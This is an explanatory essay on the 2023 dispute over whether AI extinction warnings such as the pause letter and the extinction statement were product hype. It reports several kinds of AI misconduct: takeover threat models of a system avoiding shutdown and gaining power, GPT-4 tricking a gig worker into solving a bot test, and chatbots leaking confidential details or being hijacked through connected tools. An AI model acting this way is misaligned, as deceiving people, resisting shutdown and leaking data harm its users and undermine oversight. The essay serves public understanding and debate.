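# The Argument That AI Extinction Warnings Are Hype for AI Products

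## The two warnings of 2023 and the people who disputed them

In the spring of 2023, scientists and technology executives published two warnings that advanced AI could cause humanity to lose control of its future or go extinct. In March, more than a thousand of them signed an open letter asking AI companies to halt their largest training runs for six months. In May, several hundred signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several scholars of AI ethics answered that such warnings amount to advertising. They argued that the programs then in the news were statistical text generators, and that describing them as the early stages of a superhuman mind flatters the companies that sell them. Safety researchers, who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, replied that the fear was sincere and older than the products.

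### How a large language model produces text

The dispute centres on large language models, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. These models predict the next word from the words before it, as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru explained in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In practice, the program splits the text into pieces that are words or parts of words, and the model computes the probability that each piece in its vocabulary comes next. After "the capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris". The program picks a piece, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. A paragraph takes a hundred or more repetitions.

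The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual process. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions slightly. Nobody programs in the grammar or the facts. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which does little except continue text and may well follow a question with more questions.

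Developers therefore train it further by showing it chosen examples of the work they want and by using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less so. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers have used such training to build "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning system compared a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Developers can also build an AI agent by connecting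 a model to a web browser, a memory and other tools and letting it work in a loop towards a goal the user sets.

"It only predicts the next word" correctly describes how a language model produces text, even a reasoning system, but it leaves out part of the training. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities no longer simply estimate how a page from the internet would continue, because training has shifted them towards outputs that earned reward. Although the chatbots of early 2023 had already been trained on human feedback, most of the work on reasoning and agents came after both warnings. Arguments about the 2023 models, from either side, may therefore not apply to later ones.

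### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a think tank whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, according to Fortune (2023). Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

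"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Models already on the market could stay there. If the labs would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

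Their case began with claims about the present. Contemporary systems, they wrote, were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and the labs were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. For the first claim they cited OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of GPT-4 by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Both came from companies with a stake in the model, which matters for any charge that the letter passed on a sales claim. They then asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. These questions move from a harm that people could already observe in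 2023 to one that no system could then cause, and the letter did not mark the change.

By the night of 28 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the philosophers Seth Lazar and Huw Price, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. Three days later the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, and the total has since reached 31,810. Some early names were false because the letter had leaked before its release date and people had added others without their agreement. The institute conceded that not all the real signatories agreed with every word.

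### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, followed with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the center wrote that it kept the statement brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and this format would let them do so and show one another how many experts shared the concern.

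Bengio and Russell signed again. This time Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, joined them, as did three chief executives of leading labs who had not signed the letter: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signatories from well outside the industry included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350.

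The letter's signatories could be wrong about GPT-4, but the statement contains no claim about GPT-4 or any other existing system. Someone could sign it while thinking the chatbots of 2023 were rather stupid, so long as they thought the eventual risk deserved serious attention. The statement also contains no request to stop anything. Complying with the letter would have set the leading labs back half a year, whereas a chief executive could sign the statement and start a larger training run the next day. Goudarzi asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much.

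Critics can therefore point to the letter's wording as exaggerated. To criticize the statement, they have to rely on who signed it and on what the public is likely to conclude about today's products from the word "extinction".

### The ethics scholars and the safety researchers

Most of the prominent critics had spent years on the harms of AI systems already in use. In *Gender Shades*, Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial facial analysis software often failed on women of colour. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team and proposed "model cards", documents in which developers would set out how they had tested a model. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, told a US House committee in January 2020 that software for reading people's emotions lacked scientific support (Sharma, 2024, *To Be, Or Not To Be?*). *The Fallacy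 of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) catalogued products that did not work, such as the Michigan system that falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud.

Some of these scholars had already been in a dispute with a large AI company. In 2020 Gebru wrote a paper on the risks of ever larger language models with Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and others. Google asked her to withdraw it, according to Kahn's *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (2020). She set conditions and said she would respond after her vacation. Her manager's manager then told her team that the company had accepted her resignation. "I hadn't resigned," Gebru wrote in a post that Information Age reproduced. Google maintains that she had, according to MultiLingual's *Timnit Gebru and The Problem with Large Language Models*. More than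 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported.

Google fired Mitchell in 2021. The paper came out that March as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists one author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Mitchell. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance; the parrot stands for a program that produces coherent sentences by repeating patterns.) Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where the sociologist Alex Hanna joined her. When AI executives professed alarm about their own technology in 2023, these authors had first-hand reasons for suspicion. They were also surprised and annoyed that the pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in its footnotes as evidence of profound risks to humanity.

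Safety researchers had instead been studying what would happen if people built an AI more capable than themselves. The letter's reference list is a fair sample of their reading before 2023 and includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible*, and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A central worry in this literature is that a very capable system might pursue a goal its makers did not quite intend. It would then have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with nearly any goal.

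The Future of Life Institute defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system competitive with the best humans at almost any task, and several companies say they aim to build it. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is a hypothetical AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so the term also covers a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Longtermism is the ethical view that the welfare of people in the far future is a key moral priority today. Longtermists have an extra reason to want to prevent extinction, because it would prevent all those later lives, but people can also oppose it simply because they don't want to die.

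Some of this work went on in non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014, and the Center for AI Safety, which is directed by Dan Hendrycks and combines research with advocacy. Much of it went on inside the companies. Victoria Krakovna, who signed the letter, was both a researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and researchers who had left OpenAI formed Anthropic. A critic who suspects that warnings serve the industry can point to such ties, but they don't show which way the influence ran, since people who already feared AI might join a lab to make it safer.

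The two groups were never clearly separate. The institute said in March 2023 that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were also deeply concerning. It also said it had supported action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Marian Croak, the head of Google's center for responsible AI, signed the extinction statement. The ethics scholars also don't all hold the same view of the future.

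### Criti-hype and the question in dispute

The critics' suspicion already had a name, "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Raji and colleagues explain it as criticism that both needs hype and feeds on it. The critic accepts the seller's account of what the product can do, but calls it dangerous instead of marvellous. One of Vinsel's examples is research on disinformation. Technology companies promote the idea that their recommendation algorithms can steer what people buy and how they vote, and some researchers repeated this as a reason for alarm. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms have little power to do either. If that is correct, those researchers lent credibility to an exaggerated marketing claim.

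In June 2023 VICE devoted a podcast episode to Vinsel's idea and extended it to talk of AI doom. Whether the idea extends that far is disputed. According to the hype reading, warnings of AI catastrophe exaggerate what AI can do and so promote it, whatever the speaker intends. A warning fits this reading only if it both exaggerates and promotes, since an accurate warning can still help sales and an exaggerated one can frighten customers away.

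## Objections to the pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter cited research in footnotes, and within a day one of the cited researchers publicly objected to it. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the cited works supported the letter's claims.

### The letter's footnotes

The letter opens by claiming that extensive research has shown that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The Future of Life Institute cited twelve works in support, listed alphabetically, starting with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. But in that paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote about the language models of 2020, such as GPT-3, and did not suggest that any of them rivalled a human being.

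For the claim that current systems were "becoming human-competitive", the letter relied on Microsoft's "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports part of the claim. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor. But it ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a practice site for programmers. In the abstract, OpenAI described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and the report warned that GPT-4 invented facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience.

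The phrase "becoming human-competitive" is loose enough to be consistent with OpenAI's more cautious description of GPT-4. But the letter left out OpenAI's qualification, so someone who read only the letter would not have learned of it. This goes a step beyond Vinsel's criti-hype, because the product's critics omitted a caveat that the seller itself had given.

### The *Stochastic Parrots* authors respond

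Bender responded first, in a series of Twitter posts. She wrote that the letter was "dripping with" AI hype and misused her research, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. She and her co-authors had warned against the rush to ever larger language models, so she was closer to the letter on whether labs should slow down than her tone suggested. But the risks they had in mind, which "have never been about 'too powerful AI'", were power concentrating in a few hands, systems that reproduce oppression, damage to the information people rely on, and the energy the models consume.

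Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* included another of her posts, in which she agreed that the labs were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was building one. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported her argument that talk of doom benefits AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are.

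On 31 March, Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a joint statement through DAIR, Gebru's institute. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including one they had made themselves in 2021, for "provenance and watermarking systems" to help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they wrote that these recommendations "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought the hype steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

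They thought that phrase was harmful as well as inaccurate. Language that inflates what automated systems can do and describes them in human terms "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". People who believe that may trust ChatGPT's answers too readily. They may also hold the wrong party responsible, because saying that "machines" flood the internet with falsehoods can obscure the role of a company that released a text generator without checking what it would be used for. According to the summary at the top of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

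The four listed the harms they meant, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduced the list. They said that companies exploit workers and commit "massive data theft" to make products that profit a handful of firms, that the spread of synthetic media reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information, and that a few people gain power while inequality grows. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who was not one of the four, suggested more specific rules to Vice. She proposed making companies disclose more about their training data and their models' capabilities, and legislating where and when anyone may use the models.

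They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society needs time to adapt to what AI will do to it. They wrote that the race to build larger systems is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and that people could decide otherwise. They questioned whether the labs should be setting the direction at all, a more radical position than that of the institute, which asked for a pause so that the labs could go on more safely.

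The objection to the word "minds" is mostly fair. The institute used the word twice in the letter, where it added only some drama to an argument that didn't need it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the institute as writing, a few months before the letter, that the existential risk from AI comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence". On that view, a program that plans and acts well enough to do great damage is dangerous whatever anyone calls it. The objection to "minds" therefore doesn't apply to the worry about competence.

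The letter is mixed on accountability. It refers to disruptions "that AI will cause", which leaves out the people who chose to build and sell AI. But it also says that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and it calls for outside audits and for liability for harm, which would let people sue companies. At a press conference that week, Bengio complained of a dangerous concentration of power. Vice reported that Tegmark said the current risk was that "we lose control to a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". This concern is nearly the same as the last item on the critics' own list.

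### Mitchell's complaints and the dispute over citation

Mitchell, who by then worked at Hugging Face, made two further complaints in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The first was that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute answered in an FAQ published the same day. It said that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is workable in principle, but in March 2023 outsiders would have had trouble setting the threshold at GPT-4's level. OpenAI had declined to publish how much computation it had used, citing the competitive landscape and safety.

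Her second complaint was that the institute, "by treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given", had asserted priorities and a narrative that benefit its supporters. She added that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The supporter most people had in mind was Elon Musk. According to PC Gamer, his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms in 2018. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "quite hilarious" to think he was trying to slow down the competition.

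The suspicion of a commercial motive had some basis, since a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back the leading developers while leaving others free to catch up. That is a reason to check the letter's claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

Tegmark also had to explain why the letter cited people who disagreed with it. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he said. He added that a citation doesn't mean the person endorses the letter, or that the institute endorses everything the person thinks.

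The pause letter cites *Stochastic Parrots* in a sentence about the risks of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", but *Stochastic Parrots* denies that the models it studied had any such intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, may have made this mistake because it already believed that large language models were becoming human-competitive, and so read a paper on their risks as a paper on the risks of human-competitive AI. The paper would have supported a plainer sentence saying that large language models pose serious risks to society.

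Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the institute's citation of her work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which she co-wrote, argues that the AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing how people make decisions about them. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She agreed with some of the letter's points, and her work does concern profound risks to humanity, but those risks don't depend on human-competitive machines. Her position shows that someone can take extinction seriously and still think the letter misidentified where the risk comes from.

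The disputes over two of the letter's twelve citations do not undermine the other ten. Bostrom and Russell, for example, do write about machines that match or exceed people. Hendrycks, whose work was also cited, told Reuters that he stood by the letter because it is sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating. But the institute lost the appearance that research on today's harms and research on future catastrophe had reached the same conclusion.

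### Narayanan and Kapoor's three pairs of harms

Two days before the joint statement, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the letter "criti-hype". Their *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) accepts that misinformation, safety and effects on labour are three of the main risks of AI. They object that in each case the institute chose a speculative version of the problem over one that was already hurting people.

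They began with the question about letting machines flood our information channels with propaganda. Writing disinformation, they argued, was never the hard part; the hard part is getting it in front of people. Language models good enough to write it had been freely available for some time, and they had seen no prominent campaign that used them. The real danger came from ordinary users who trust automated answers too much, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. They mentioned a popular Twitter thread about a dog whose life ChatGPT had saved with a correct diagnosis. Nobody writes a popular thread about the wrong diagnoses, so the public hears about the successes. (They also pointed to errors in articles that the news site CNET had drafted with an automated tool.)

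Narayanan and Kapoor made the charge of criti-hype in their answer to the letter's question about automating away all the jobs. The institute, they wrote, had taken OpenAI's claims about GPT-4's exam results at face value, though tests designed for humans are a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. The bar exam relies on the fact that people who pass it can usually do much else that a lawyer needs to do, and nobody had shown that this was true of GPT-4. By depicting the models as much more powerful than they were, the letter helped to portray the companies as "creators of otherworldly tools". Meanwhile, those companies were shifting power away from workers. Some had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting them, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. A pause on new models would not help any of these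 people. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, but doubted that the political will existed.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the letter's question about losing control of civilization by pointing to the security of existing products. Users had already gotten nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details. Once companies connect such models to email and other software, an attacker might use them to steal personal data, shut down systems or spread a worm from one assistant to the next, even if the models become no more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor did recognize the need to think about AI's long-term impact, and Narayanan wrote on Twitter that the letter's questions were "valid long-term concerns". But in the Vice article that quoted this post, he also called them "nonsense" and "ridiculous". Perhaps he meant that the questions were fair ones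 about the distant future but absurd as a description of the choice people faced in March 2023.

Of the objections from that week, this one comes nearest to the full hype reading, because it alleges both exaggeration and promotion. The exam argument shows that the institute had weak evidence for its sentence about contemporary systems, but not that the sentence was false. The letter's concern about what later systems might do doesn't depend on how GPT-4 did on the bar exam. The post gives no evidence about customers or investors to support its claim of promotion. It also complains, as did Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, that such fears draw attention away from present harms. That is plausible, but nobody had measured it at that point.

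### The case against containment

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the pause itself. They thought the institute had a "containment mindset", suited to dangers like nuclear weapons that a few governments can control. Language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the cost was falling fast, and the know-how was already widespread. Programmers were also compressing models into files that were too small to contain and could run on ordinary hardware. A four-gigabyte version of Meta's LLaMA, roughly in GPT-3's class, could run on a 2020 MacBook Air.

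The critics introduced the nuclear comparison. The examples of past restraint in the letter's notes are human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The Future of Life Institute, in its answers to questions, added the example of scientists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules. That is a better precedent for the pause the letter asked for, because the researchers stopped voluntarily and later resumed.

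The laptop argument is also weaker than it looks against this proposal. The institute wanted to stop training runs larger than GPT-4's, which it said only "a very small pool of actors" could carry out. The spread of small models doesn't make those larger runs easier to hide.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger objection in the same post, writing that model size was no longer the main source of new capabilities. They expected the gains, and the new risks, to come mostly from connecting models to other software through plug-ins and thousands of apps. If that was right, the labs could have fully complied with the pause while continuing much of the work that worried people. The pause itself covered only model size, though the institute also asked for safer existing systems and new regulators.

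Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to treat AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool. This approach suits the harms they emphasized, which arise when a company sells something to the public. It offers less protection against a model that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory, before there is any product to inspect. They regarded that danger as remote, so they had little reason to design rules for it. The choice of remedy therefore depends on how serious one thinks the risk is, and can't settle that disagreement.

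### The institute and the signatories reply

The Future of Life Institute responded to the question "Doesn't your letter just fuel AI hype?" by repeating that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". This was if anything a bolder claim than the letter's, which said that systems were "becoming" human-competitive, and the institute offered no new evidence for it. Its stronger arguments were that many leading scientists think AGI is achievable, several companies are trying to build it, and no known law of nature forbids it. It added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but said that if not, the implications are profound.

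The institute told readers who still thought AGI was hype that AI was dangerous enough without it. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also design novel biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could be prompted into tricking a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. A man had recently killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. These examples make a decent case for regulation. They also resemble the harms that the critics wanted the letter to be about, since all of them are possible with systems well short of AGI.

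Some signatories defended the letter while rejecting its picture of the technology. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing sceptic about language models, signed it but wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that he still found the models unreliable and did not think they were close to AGI. He saw their unreliability as a reason to slow down, and feared that they could "rip apart our social fabric" given how quickly and irresponsibly companies were deploying them. He added that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as long-term ones.

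Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories in spring 2023, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also a computer scientist, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed because they wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, or to give cautious people inside the companies some cover. The sample is small, and people with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence about the signatories as a whole.

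These interviews are evidence against the charge that the signatories had been taken in by a sales pitch, but they support another version of the hype charge. A newspaper reader in March 2023 saw a thousand experts warning of "powerful digital minds" and had no way of knowing that some of them didn't believe in any such thing. If the wording exaggerated, their signatures still made the exaggeration more credible.

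Casey Newton of Platformer called the criticisms of the letter, including Bender's, "good and necessary" but sided with the letter. He thought change was happening faster than people could absorb it, and that a short pause on larger models was a small request. One can accept nearly everything the critics said about the wording and still support a pause, and Bender's own objection to the rush towards larger models is also a reason for one.

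The labs did not pause. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute claimed in a press release that its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists what had happened since the letter: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing widespread public concern. The letter may have contributed to some of this, though the extinction statement had also appeared by then.

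## The extinction statement and the critics' answers, May 2023 to early 2024

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). But he signed the extinction statement in May, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

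Their signatures allowed the critics to make a different accusation. In March, the critics had accused the letter's signatories of believing what AI companies said about their products, the mistake Vinsel called criti-hype. In May, some of the people issuing the warning also sold the products, so critics could ask what the sellers stood to gain without having to argue that anyone had been fooled.

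Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the companies were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight, but told the magazine of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) was harsher, asking why tech billionaires were pretending to be scared.

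The charge of self-interest fits some signatories much better than others. More than 100 professors signed, and many of them had no AI product to sell. The Center for AI Safety, rather than the companies, chose the word "extinction". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Will Douglas Heaven, who wrote *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* for MIT Technology Review, that the center had considered "existential risk" but rejected it because people read so many things into it. Heaven reported that the center wanted to make clear it did not mean damage to the economy.

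At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had second thoughts. Two days after the statement came out, Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." He worried about catastrophe from AI and robots because they act on the physical world directly, but he expected people to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived.

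### Critics who put other risks first

One of the most careful answers, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), appeared on the same day as the statement. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, wrote it with Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized the letter as criti-hype. They allowed that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made it more probable that some future system would wipe out humanity. But they objected to making this risk a global priority, because they thought other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent.

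Lazar and colleagues worried mainly about what people would do with AI. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same harm as a rogue AI, and much sooner. In their view, the greatest risks from technology had always come from the people who controlled it and used it to gather wealth and power. The executives who had signed the statement were in the best position to do that with AI, and the rules those executives proposed against future rogue systems would strengthen their position further. Lazar and colleagues distrusted people who wanted both to profit from AI and to be trusted to protect the world from it.

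They also asked the signatories what they really believed. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If runaway AI was still some way off and needed an unpredictable scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed, the harms already under way should come first.

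This is a good question to put to the executives. They could answer that a less careful rival would go ahead without them, but that answer also suits their business. The question is weaker against the other signatories, because it ignores the possibility that the danger is ten years away and will take ten years to prepare for. Yoshua Bengio held roughly this view. He thought superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away and governments were so slow that they should start preparing immediately.

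Lazar and colleagues ended by asking whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all, a question few people on either side were raising. If no majority does, the case for stopping is stronger than anything in the extinction statement, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of extinction.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in an essay for Undark that the warning would serve the AI industry, though he thought most of the signatories, some of them his mentors and friends, were genuinely concerned. He considered the risk low because he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or evade every effort to contain it.

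Calo argued that to deal with biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and rising energy use, companies would have to spend money on staff and other resources, which shareholders dislike. To "mitigate the risk of extinction", he suspected, they would only have to pay for some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to friendly computer science labs. He also called doomsaying "great marketing", because a technology that could end humanity must be powerful, and any business, agency or school that goes without it will fear being left behind. Governments may likewise decide that they can't let China win.

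Calo's argument doesn't require anyone to lie, which makes it more plausible than UnHerd's version. He didn't quite keep to it, because in his last lines he wrote of "pretending" that AI poses an existential threat. His evidence was also thin. He pointed out that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if European rules became too burdensome. That shows that OpenAI wanted light regulation, but not that frightened customers buy more.

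Other people with AI to sell rejected the warnings that critics called advertising. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called it an absurd use of people's time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote an essay against it with three researchers at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

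In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely but not impossible. They found that one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing the environment, and argued that AI could do none of these alone. It depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, and would do so until someone had automated the whole economy from mining to data centres. Because robotics was progressing much more slowly than software, they argued, people would have plenty of warning and many chances to intervene. They also expected a superintelligence to protect humanity, much as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen.

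That last step supports a weaker conclusion than they wanted. An AI that needed people to run its power plants would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Permanent loss of control also counts as an existential risk, and it could come well before full automation.

Richards and colleagues' argument about priorities is better. They compared the case for worrying about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else and ends the debate. But people don't set priorities that way. An asteroid could wipe us out, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing it because they judge it improbable. They wanted research on extinction from AI to continue at a similarly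 modest level. Their argument still depends on how probable extinction is, and "extremely unlikely" was their own judgement.

### Critics who denied the risk

Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the messaging service Signal, did not think AI posed an existential risk. She told Heaven that there was no more evidence for one in 2023 than there had been in 1950. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said, adding that it is exciting to be afraid. In a longer version of the article, which Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*, she compares the belief to religious fervour.

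She had explained the comparison a month earlier in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. When a program seems to listen and respond eagerly, she argued, people fall into a kind of trance and start to believe that someone is there. She likened this to children telling ghost stories, which carry emotional weight, terrify everybody and become hard to disbelieve. She saw no evidence that large models had any "spark of consciousness", and said people could still unplug the servers.

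This is a theory about why sincere people are afraid, and it could be true of some of them whether or not the danger is real. To judge the danger, we have to look at the argument for it. Heaven reported a version from Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the statement. Vold said it is possible that humans will build a machine that can outsmart all other intelligences, that they will be unable to control it, and that it will do things they do not want. Vold admitted that speculation about how or when this might happen is "subjective and not empirically verifiable".

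That concedes much of Whittaker's complaint, but her comparison with 1950 goes too far. In 1950 no machine could hold a conversation, and by 2023 GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam. That progress made it more plausible that people would one day build a machine that could outsmart them. It was much weaker evidence about whether they could control one, and Whittaker had a stronger case on that point.

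In August 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender attacked the evidence behind the warnings in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called the idea of all-powerful machines going rogue a "fantasy" and accused "AI doomers" of supporting it with "junk science" from corporate labs. By this they meant research that can't be reproduced, is shielded by trade secrecy, and uses tests that don't measure what they are supposed to.

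They gave two examples. Microsoft's 155-page "Sparks" paper claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4's output. OpenAI's own reporting on GPT-4, as they read it, claimed that the company's systems could solve problems that were not in their training data. They wrote that nobody outside OpenAI could test this because the company would not share or describe the data.

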